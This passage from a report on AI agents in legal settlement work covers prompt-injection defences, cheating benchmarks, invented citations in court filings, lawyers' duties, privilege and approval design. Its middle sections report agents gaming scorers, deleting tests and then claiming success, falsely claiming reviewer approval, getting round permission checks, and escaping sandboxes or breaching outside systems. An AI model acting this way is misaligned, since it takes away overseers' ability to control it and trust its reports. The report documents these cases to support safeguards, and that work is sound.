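There is less evidence on limits placed around the model. *Prompt Injection Evals* (Mikhalev, 2026) tested six models behind the same boundary and reports that nothing left the company. The case for such limits rests mainly on how software works. An agent run with no function that can transmit anything cannot send an e-mail, however persuasive a planted instruction is.

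A list of permitted recipients gives little protection against an opponent, because the owner's lawyer must be on it to receive the proposal. The harness could instead use a different list for each run, so that the run with access to the builder's minimum can write only to the builder's lawyer.

Even with separate workspaces, a summary of a hostile file may carry the planted instruction into the next run. The builder's lawyer could therefore combine several defences. One run would compare the two drafts without access to the client's file. A second run, unable to contact anyone, would use the list of changes and the client's file to write advice. The lawyer would then send the reply. A planted instruction could still distort the advice, but it could not make the agent send the $47,000 figure to the owner.

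The harness has to enforce these limits itself. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started subagents with the checks switched off. This conduct was aimed at finishing the user's task and appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. A firm should test each block before relying on it, for example by telling the agent to e-mail a test address and checking that nothing arrives.

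### Cheating without an attacker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The figure for each of the 20 models is the share of its runs that involved cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating meant tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a store of software files that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

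A settlement agent could take a similar shortcut. If the mediator tells it to resolve every open marker in a draft, it could delete the markers without confirming any of the facts, and the draft would look finished.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

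Small differences in this table mean little, since the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. A low cheating rate does not imply resistance to attack, or vice versa. Two Gemini 4 models did best in PromptArmor's test, but Google's models trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic here. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Whether these rates matter for legal work is open to dispute. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more serious ones. Faisal supports this view with Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to worse misconduct. This is a reason to avoid the models at the bottom of the table, but neither 62.8% nor 0.8% can be used as an estimate for settlement drafts, because the rate depends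 heavily on the task and the instructions.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. A strict prohibition and a warning of automatic failure cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* offered 13 models shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and they took them at rates from 0% to 13.9%.

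Agents can also pick up cheating from earlier work they see. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A law firm might therefore keep a record of bad drafts for its staff but leave them out of the folder that agents read on the next run.

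Settlement drafting differs from these tests in ways that could push the rate up or down. A proposal usually goes to a lawyer instead of an automatic scorer, so the agent has less to tamper with. But the lawyer may have no quick way to see that the agent skipped some documents, as Geng and Liu's agents sometimes did.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that recognising a test influenced a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. Anthropic said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, so nobody can correct the published rates for this effect.

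Records of real use avoid part of this problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that the conversion was complete. Others falsely claimed a reviewing agent had approved their work.

Asking the agent what it did is an unreliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The harness should therefore keep its own log of the files the agent opened and the messages it sent, and record the lawyer's approval somewhere the agent cannot write to.

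## Court records, incident reports and accounts from practice

Court orders and incident reports prove that a failure has happened in real work and often record its consequences, but they can't show how often it happens. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that the public sees only the cases of invented citations in which someone got caught and the court reported it.

Settlement work leaves even fewer public records. A judge who finds an invented case in a brief may issue a public order, but an opponent who finds one in a settlement proposal can reject the argument and say nothing. Most of the public record therefore concerns briefs and motions.

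### Counting invented citations

In the first high-profile case, Mata v. Avianca (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and for defending them when challenged. The main public count is now *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. It lists decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. Charlotin leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions at his discretion.

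*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and he doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem.

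Counts for the latest quarters may still be incomplete. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells American legal data, counted 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October. The database has since grown by 150 cases, but only 117 cases date from the whole fourth quarter, so some of the new entries are probably from earlier in the year.

Different collections also produce different counts. In early June, UNC Law Library compared Charlotin's American cases with those that carried a warning about invented citations on Lexis and Westlaw, the two main commercial databases:

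| Collection | Federal cases | State cases |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 |

The three sources roughly agree on federal cases, but Charlotin lists more than twice as many state cases as Westlaw. Most ordinary disputes, like the builder's, go to state courts, so the records are probably least complete for the disputes in which people would most often use a settlement agent.

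Of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted in October, people without lawyers account for 885 and lawyers for 587. About four in five of the lawyer entries don't identify the tool. Of the 117 that do, roughly half mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. These figures can't show which kind of tool is safer, because nobody knows how many lawyers use each kind. Among the lawyer entries that list a sum of money, the median was $3,000 and the largest about $110,000, but some of these sums are the opponent's legal fees rather than fines.

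AI use is much more common than these cases. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies in which detection software flagged AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers. The share is approximate because the software makes mistakes, and it includes filings in which AI did no harm.

### Filings that passed a lawyer's review

A tool built for legal research does not prevent these errors. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed defence lawyer in Kentucky had a staff member upload case documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which wrote the first draft of an appeal brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", and then found three quotations that were not in the cited sources. The brief also claimed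 that the court had overturned a longer sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it.

Every source in the brief was real, so a search for the cited cases would have found them all. The lawyer had never faced discipline in a 40-year career, and he admitted the errors promptly. The court still refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to disciplinary bodies. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

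A firm policy and a separate citation check failed to prevent similar errors in Delaware. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes how the chair of the AI subcommittee at Richards, Layton & Finger, a partner, used Perplexity Enterprise to help draft and shorten a brief. The firm was testing Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, at the time. It required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. A junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations, but the partner filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

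Five days later, the opponents told the court about invented quotations and legal claims, and the partner filed a correction the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, according to the judge's order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026). For example, it still cited a decision for the idea that fiduciaries (people with a duty to act for others) usually share the financial interests of those they serve, although the decision concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. The judge later ordered the partner to pay $2,500 but spared the firm because of its policy and training. The partner's clients won the underlying dispute.

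Sullivan & Cromwell, a well-known Wall Street law firm, had similar safeguards. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that an emergency motion the firm filed on 9 April 2026, in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings, contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the Bankruptcy Code. The firm told the judge that its staff had not followed its AI policy and that its separate review of citations had missed the errors. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) counted roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related papers, some of which fixed ordinary human mistakes rather than hallucinations.

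In all three cases, a judge or an opponent found the errors by reading the sources. Usually no judge reads a settlement proposal, and the opponent has little reason to point out a mistake in its own favour. If the builder's agent left a payment out of a proposal, the restaurant owner might accept the lower total.

How a lawyer responds to an error can affect the penalty. Vaquill quotes the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, as saying that a lawyer it fined $2,500 would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming. The US Justice Department's misconduct office found that a department lawyer had blamed false quotations on a draft filed by mistake, without disclosing that they came from AI. The office referred him for possible discipline.

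Confidential material can also leak without a malicious file. Brinsa describes a separate finding that a Justice Department lawyer uploaded documents to a public AI platform against department policy. The uploads included two documents under a court's protective order and records with employees' medical information. A mediator's assistant who pasted caucus notes into a personal chatbot account would be making the same mistake. Kim, a dispute-resolution practitioner, therefore recommends in the December 2026 commentary *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI* that companies extend their AI rules and contracts to mediation as well as everyday office software.

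### A settled claim and a lawsuit against OpenAI

In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago over a claim that Nippon had already settled. The following details are Nippon's allegations. According to *The case was settled but ChatGPT thought otherwise*, a legal commentary on the complaint, Graciela Dela Torre stopped receiving long-term disability benefits in November 2021 and sued the insurer a year later. They settled in January 2024, and she signed a release giving up any future claims against Nippon.

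About a year later she asked her lawyer whether she could reopen the case. He told her the release prevented it, and she turned to ChatGPT. A court rejected her motion to reopen in February 2025. She then used ChatGPT to draft a new complaint and 44 more filings over the next year, several of which cited cases that do not exist, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life Sues OpenAI Unlicensed Law Practice* (2026).

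Nippon is suing OpenAI for tortious interference with contract (wrongfully causing someone to break an agreement), abuse of process and practising law without a licence (Bloomberg Law, *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit*, 2026). In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. It argues that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (RTÉ, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*), and that Nippon should direct its complaint at people who misuse the chatbot to file faulty motions (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). The case was still pending on 9 October.

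The ruling may not settle whether an AI company can practise law. Kalish explains that Illinois has one statute against unlicensed practice by individuals and another, from 1917, that bars corporations from providing legal services. The 1917 statute seems a better fit for OpenAI, but Nippon relied on the other one. If the judge dismisses the claim because the statute Nippon used covers only individuals, another insurer could sue under the 1917 law.

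If the allegations are true, the release was legally effective, since the court refused to reopen the case. But it didn't stop Dela Torre from filing more papers, which Nippon had to respond to. The dispute is about advice given after a settlement, so it provides little evidence of whether AI would have drafted the original agreement well. A party's agent asked about a signed settlement should look for the release first and refer any plan to challenge it to a lawyer.

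AI-written agreements can cause trouble even when they contain no false citations. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* criticises several documents that licensed lawyers signed but which, in the writer's view, did not reflect their own analysis. One was a stipulation, a written agreement between the parties about an issue in the case. A court can check whether a cited case exists, but it's much harder to prove that a lawyer gave no thought to a document. Settlement terms contain few citations, so a careless draft may show no obvious sign of how it was written.

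### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In July 2026 OpenAI said its agents had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Anthropic later admitted that its own models had escaped a testing environment. None of these agents was doing legal work.

In later reports, both companies blamed minor operational mistakes that had left agents with internet access, and tasks so hard, or even impossible, that the agents cheated.

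OpenAI's agents also took over DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. Outside researchers documented the incident. OpenAI said it had not published the case because it resembled others it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. If a company leaves out similar cases, its list may still give a fair picture of the kinds of failure, but outsiders can't use it to work out how many failures occurred.

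METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, scores incidents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its task and how much it tried to hide this. The agent did both in 25 incidents, and in five of those it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all.

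### What lawyers report about their clients

Lawyers have told reporters that their clients' use of AI makes cases harder to settle. Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* (November 2026) lists three complaints: clients get unrealistic expectations about their claims, bring inaccurate or irrelevant case law, and second-guess their lawyers more often.

*More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026) describes similar experiences at two firms. At Meyer Wilson Werning in Ohio, some clients have used AI advice to tell their lawyers what outcome to expect, even when it contradicted the lawyers' own advice. Others have shared their financial records with chatbots. Samanth Kompa, an employment lawyer in Ontario, has had to talk clients out of legally invalid claims they had developed with AI against managers or colleagues.

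An inflated claim can block a settlement even if the client is realistic about the odds of winning. Suppose a chatbot persuades the builder that the renovation claim is worth $210,000 instead of $120,000. With the same 60% chance of winning and $25,000 in further costs, the builder's minimum rises from $47,000 to 0.6 × 210,000 − 25,000 = $101,000. The owner will pay at most $97,000, so the $50,000 range in which they could have settled disappears.

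These accounts fit the experiments on flattery, but they come from lawyers, who have a stake in the matter. A lawyer is more likely to remember a client who rejected good advice than one whose chatbot explained why an offer was reasonable. Clients also overestimated their claims before they had chatbots, and the accounts include no comparison group.

The available survey figure doesn't resolve this. Lawyers Weekly's *Your AI-armed client isn’t the problem. How we respond might be* (2026), an article sponsored by the legal technology company LawY, reports that two thirds of client-facing lawyers have seen AI change how clients behave. That could include clients arriving better prepared. It would be more useful to ask lawyers about their last ten settled and unsettled cases, and to ask the clients separately whether AI had changed the sum they would accept.

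Judges have objected more to careless use of AI than to AI itself. Will's order calls generative AI a powerful tool for streamlining legal practice, provided a lawyer verifies the output. Law360's *Attys Urged To Challenge Clients Who Demand AI Research* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in Connecticut told lawyers to resist clients who demand AI research, because the technology "aims to please" and can misstate the law.

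Meyer Wilson Werning now asks new clients whether and how they use AI, and both it and Kompa's firm cover AI use in their engagement agreements. The answer may show a lawyer preparing a settlement where a client's figure came from while there is still time to compare it with the evidence.

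## Who must approve what

Only the client can decide to settle a lawsuit. A lawyer may accept an offer only with the client's permission, and neither a mediator nor a language model can decide for the client. Most other rules on settlement agents also come from older duties of lawyers and mediators. These rules establish who is responsible for a step, but they don't show whether that person's approval catches mistakes. For example, the Delaware law firm whose brief contained invented quotations had a review policy.

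### The lawyer's duties

Nearly every American state has adopted some version of the American Bar Association (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.2 requires a lawyer to follow the client's decision on whether to settle. The client may give permission in advance, for example to accept anything above $60,000, and may withdraw it at any time. Under Rule 1.4, the lawyer must promptly pass on any offer from the other side unless the client has already said what they would accept or refuse.

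An agent that sorts e-mail could cause a lawyer to breach this second duty without anyone noticing. Suppose the restaurant owner's lawyer raises the offer from $55,000 to $58,000 late on a Friday, and the builder's agent files the message under "routine". The builder's lawyer never sees the offer but still has a duty to report it. The agent should therefore send a person every message that might contain an offer.

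Other rules require lawyers to be competent, keep client information confidential and supervise helpers who are not lawyers. The ABA applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). As the D.C. Bar notes, the opinion requires lawyers to have a reasonable, current understanding of what a tool can and can't do. They must also get the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.

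Under the opinion, lawyers should also consult the client when an AI's output, such as an estimate of how a trial will end, will influence a significant decision. If a model produced the 60% estimate behind the builder's $47,000 minimum, the lawyer should tell him so before he relies on it.

State bars have since addressed agents. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* creates no new duties. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also works from existing rules but is much more specific. Under the California guidance, lawyers must limit an agent's access to e-mail, client files and calendars, and must supervise it more closely the more freedom it has. They must not let it send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review, or let it file documents or communicate with a court by itself.

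The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) is milder, calling it "prudent" to make an agent's independent actions subject to a lawyer's approval. It is about chatbots that recruit and sign up clients, which may explain the difference. Such opinions interpret the binding rules but usually don't bind courts.

A court order can be stricter than any of them and can restrict even which files an agent reads. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark case in which Airbnb gave its opponent, Alan Tillman, confidential files that included settlement agreements. The court's protective order required a written certificate of certain safeguards before anyone submitted such files to an AI tool. Tillman kept the files on his own hard drive and let OpenAI's Codex program read the folder, arguing that he had uploaded nothing.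 On 2 December 2026 the judge ruled that giving the program access counted as submitting the files. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and made him pay some of Airbnb's legal expenses, but she did not ban AI from the rest of his case.

One safeguard in that order was that the user could delete the files from the tool. Tillman said he could erase his own copies but could not confirm that the provider's backups would be erased too. A lawyer whose agent reads the other side's invoices may have the same difficulty, so it is better to check the order before connecting the folder.

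### Whether a mediator's proposal puts pressure on the parties

The Model Standards require mediators to support self-determination, meaning that the parties decide freely and with adequate information. They also require impartiality and confidentiality. The standards predate AI agents and don't mention them.

A newer ABA opinion, number 518, covers lawyers who act as mediators. As Timken summarises it, a party's lawyer may exaggerate what the client would settle for, but a mediator may not, because people take a neutral's statements at face value. An agent that has learned from lawyers' letters could easily write "the builder will not go below $72,000". The mediator knows from caucus that the builder would take $47,000, so sending it would be a lie.

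The $72,000 proposal does not in itself seem to be improper pressure. Mediators made such proposals long before they had agents, and both sides can still refuse in private, even if an agent typed the text. But the presentation might make refusing harder. An owner who reads that "AI analysis of the case gives a fair value of $72,000" may think the sum is a finding, when it is only a convenient number near the midpoint of two offers. A ready-to-sign agreement with a 24-hour deadline would add to the pressure, particularly for someone without a lawyer.

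Most pairs in Yang and Nyarko's study accepted the AI's additions, but the experiments don't show whether they did so because the terms were good or because people defer to a finished document. Unlike those pairs, the restaurant owner has no earlier deal to fall back on, so pressure would affect him more.

A reasonable test is whether the owner could refuse without giving a reason, and without the builder or the judge finding out which side refused. He should also know how the mediator reached the sum and have time to get advice. The proposal in this example passes if the cover note explains the midpoint and gives him the full ten business days, but it fails if the agent sends daily reminders that the builder "is waiting".

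Timken advises mediators to have AI produce a range of neutral options instead of a single "verdict". This makes sense while the parties are bargaining, but a mediator's proposal needs a single set of terms. The mediator could ask the agent for several packages, choose one herself, and send it only after both sides agree to receive a proposal. It would also be prudent to tell them that an agent helped.

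### When an agent's message binds its principal

In contract law, an agent is a person or company with power to act for someone else, and software is not one. Courts are more likely to treat a language model as a tool, and then have to decide whose act its message counts as. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and held the airline liable for the chatbot's wrong advice about a refund.

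A lawyer's power to settle can come from actual or apparent authority. Actual authority is what the client permitted. Apparent authority exists when the client's words or conduct lead the other side to reasonably believe that the lawyer has permission. The lawyer's own claim to have permission is not enough to create apparent authority.

Suppose the owner's lawyer has an AI agent prepare an offer of $72,000, to discuss with the owner on Tuesday. The agent sends it on Monday, and the builder accepts within the hour. The owner had authorised only $55,000, so the offer exceeded the lawyer's actual authority. In most American states, hiring a lawyer does not by itself create apparent authority to settle, so the owner could probably escape the settlement. In Georgia he might be bound, because courts there let the other side assume that a lawyer can settle unless it knows of a limit. He could also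 be bound in other states if he had once written to the builder, "My lawyer can agree a figure for me."

An owner without a lawyer would be in a weaker position because the message came from his own account, through a tool he set up, and he could not argue that someone else acted without his permission. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no human reviewed the terms. It applies only if both sides agreed to deal electronically, but their conduct can show that agreement. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule if the program's action is legally attributable to the person.

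The uniform act also lets a person undo some errors they make when dealing with someone else's machine, but it gives no such relief to the owner, whose own machine made the error. The owner would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which helps most when the other side should have noticed the error. An offer of $720,000 would look like a typing error, but an offer of $72,000 would look genuine because it is almost exactly halfway between the last two figures.

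In a similar example from Oregon's opinion, an agent told to win a new client sends an engagement letter without asking, and the recipient might reasonably believe the lawyer has taken the case. Courts have barely tested these doctrines on language models, so lawyers should not count on getting out of a deal their software made.

If a mediator's agent sends the proposal early, neither party is bound, because the mediator has no power to contract for them. A party's agent can reduce the risk of binding its client by stating in the proposal that there is no agreement until both parties have signed. But if the proposal goes out early, the builder will still have seen a figure $17,000 above the owner's last offer.

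### Privilege after *United States v. Heppner*

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client about legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, claimed both for about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. He had used Claude on his own initiative to outline his defence, and later shared the results with his lawyers.

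In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) rejected Heppner's claims that the documents he made with Claude were protected by attorney-client privilege and as work product. They were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer and the privacy policy that applied let Anthropic train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties. Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, so the documents were not work product. Sending them to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Some of what he typed had come from his lawyers, but he waived any privilege over that information by sharing it with Claude.

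The last point is the most dangerous for settlement. If the builder pastes his lawyer's 60% estimate into a consumer chatbot and asks whether to accept $72,000, a court that follows *Heppner* could make him show the estimate to the owner.

Other courts have reached the opposite result. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided on the day Rakoff published his reasons, a Michigan judge protected the AI materials of a woman representing herself and called AI programs "tools, not persons". Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable* describes several similar rulings and attributes most of the difference to the litigant's role. People without lawyers are their own advocates, whereas Heppner had lawyers and acted without them. All these rulings came from trial courts, and no appeals court had reviewed the question by mid-2026.

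The rulings also conflict less than they seem to, because many concern different protections. Sharing a privileged communication with an outsider usually ends attorney-client privilege. Work-product protection normally ends only if the material reaches the opponent or is likely to, and an AI provider is not the opponent. A court could therefore agree with Rakoff on privilege and with *Warner* on work product.

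Courts still disagree over whether work-product protection requires a lawyer's involvement. Rakoff held that it does. The federal rule for civil cases covers documents prepared by a party as well as by the party's lawyer, which favours *Warner*. In June a Texas judge protected most of a company representative's ChatGPT conversations under a state rule broader than the one Rakoff applied. The judge still ordered the company to disclose which discovery materials it had shared with ChatGPT, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery*.

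Critics of *Heppner* compare a chatbot to a word processor that stores text on a company's servers, which nobody thinks of as a conversation. Rakoff replied that using such software doesn't make a document privileged, and that privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship". That answers the claim that talking to Claude is like talking to a lawyer, but it is less convincing for notes that a client writes for his lawyer, because drafting them in an online word processor would not normally remove their protection.

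Rakoff left open the possibility of a different result if a lawyer directs the work, because the AI might then resemble an expert who assists the lawyer. According to the National Law Review, the most important undecided case is that of a client who has a lawyer and uses a business version of an AI tool. Until a court decides that case, the builder's lawyer should run the agent, on an account whose terms forbid training on the data or disclosing it, and warn the builder not to test the proposal on a chatbot at home.

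### Mediation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that helps a court research facts and law or apply the law to a case, and AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, which covers arbitration and mediation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit the dispute resolution group to proceedings that produce legal effects for the parties, which generally includes arbitration but not mediation that ends in a voluntary agreement. Tools for the parties and their lawyers fall outside this class.

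If the renovation dispute arose in an EU country, the builder's lawyer could therefore use a drafting agent without these duties. The mediator probably could too, but this is less certain because EU law lets the parties ask a court to make their agreement enforceable like a judgment. The draft leaves such cases to national law. This creates a problem for software companies, which have to classify a product before selling it and can't know what future parties will do with their settlements. Treating a voluntary agreement as having no legal effects is also odd, since a signed settlement is a contract.

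The Act exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, including those that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, provided they don't profile people. In the Commission's examples for courts, a system that only extracts the relevant facts from claims could qualify, but one that also finds similar decisions and suggests text for the ruling could not. By analogy, the exemption could cover an arbitrator's agent that lists the invoices, but not one that researches the law on defects and drafts the award.

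Splitting that work among several agents would not avoid the high-risk classification, because the draft treats linked agents as one system. Adding a human approver would not avoid it either, because human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

The duties for this group now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026 (Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*). For consumer disputes, 2025 amendments to a separate directive require dispute-resolution bodies to tell the parties about automated decision-making. The parties may then ask for a human to review the outcome.

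### People without lawyers, and Garfield

People may represent themselves and prepare with any software they like, subject to the court's rules. Laws against the unauthorised practice of law, such as the one Nippon invokes against OpenAI, restrict those who provide legal services to others. According to Timken, a mediator who tells a party without a lawyer "I am not your lawyer" should also explain that attorney-client privilege does not cover what the party tells the mediator, and how legal information differs from legal advice.

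Confidentiality rules can also cost these parties more. In *Morgan v. V2X*, the court allowed the use of AI on confidential documents only if the provider's contract barred it from training on them or disclosing them, and allowed their deletion on request. Baker Donelson notes that the court acknowledged these terms exclude most free and cheap tools.

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, the first regulated firm in England and Wales to provide legal services through AI. It helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, starting with a reminder letter. The system takes each step only after the client approves, and named solicitors remain accountable for what it produces. It is not allowed to suggest case law, which removes the most familiar kind of hallucination, invented cases.

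Garfield could not take the builder's $120,000 claim, but its arrangement separates approving a demand from taking responsibility for its legal soundness, which people often confuse. A shopkeeper who approves a letter can confirm that she wants to demand £4,000, but she may not know whether the demand is legally sound. The solicitors are responsible for that. A party who buys a general-purpose agent can approve letters in the same way, but has no solicitor responsible for them. Garfield's authorisation shows what the regulator required of it, but doesn't measure how often its letters are right.

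### When approval becomes a reflex

People who receive too many approval requests stop reading them. An audience member raised this problem in Stanford CodeX's *Email-Based AI Agents for Law Firms* (2026), a talk by Elliot Katz, whose company Mixus sells such agents. Katz answered that the system records who approved each document, so reviewers know they will take the blame, as a junior lawyer does today. The questioner was not satisfied, because overworked people sign documents unread even when their names are on them.

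The questioner has the better argument, because a record proves who clicked but doesn't prove that anyone read the text. The Los Angeles court granted defective default judgments even though it had human reviewers.

But the objection applies only to frequent requests for approval. Suppose the builder's agent takes 80 actions and asks before each one. At 15 seconds per request, the lawyer spends 20 minutes clicking and reads almost nothing. If the agent asks only about the folders it may open, the list of agreed terms, the final text and the recipients, the lawyer can spend five minutes on each in the same time. California's guidance allows this, since it requires review of legal judgments, filings and anything that leaves the firm, but not approval of every search.

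A lawyer may approve by reflex if the request reads only "Approve action?" A screen that shows the recipient, the sum and every change since the last approved version gives the lawyer something to check. The program could also require the lawyer to type the sum before it sends an offer. To test whether its lawyers are checking, a firm could occasionally insert a request with a deliberate error, block it from going out, and count how many of these errors they catch. If they miss most of them, adding more approval steps won't help.

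### Approval by type of action

The table is for an American lawyer representing a party. A mediator approves her own agent's actions, but also needs a party's consent before passing on anything from that party's caucus. A party without a lawyer has to approve every step alone. The last column covers approval and review. Keeping the logs is mostly a precaution, although a court order may require some records.

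| Action | Who approves | What to log | Can it be undone? | Required or prudent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The lawyer, once per folder, after checking any court order | Files opened and the tool used | No, the provider may keep a copy | Limiting access is required |
| Search | Nobody for each query; the lawyer reads the authorities used | Queries and sources found | The result can be discarded, but the provider has seen the query | Verifying authorities before filing is required; approving each query is neither |
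| Draft | Nobody for a private draft; the lawyer before anyone relies on it | Versions and the source of each term | Yes | Review before use is required |
| Hold a date | Nobody for a private hold; an invitation counts as sending | Time and people needed | Yes | Prudent |
| Send | The lawyer, and the client for any offer, acceptance or refusal not authorised in advance | Exact text, recipient, time and approver | No | The client's decision is required everywhere; California also requires human review |
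| File | The lawyer | Final version, approval and court receipt | Rarely in full | Required |
| Sign a settlement | The client, or a person the client has expressly authorised | Signed version and proof of authority | Only by agreement or court order | Required |
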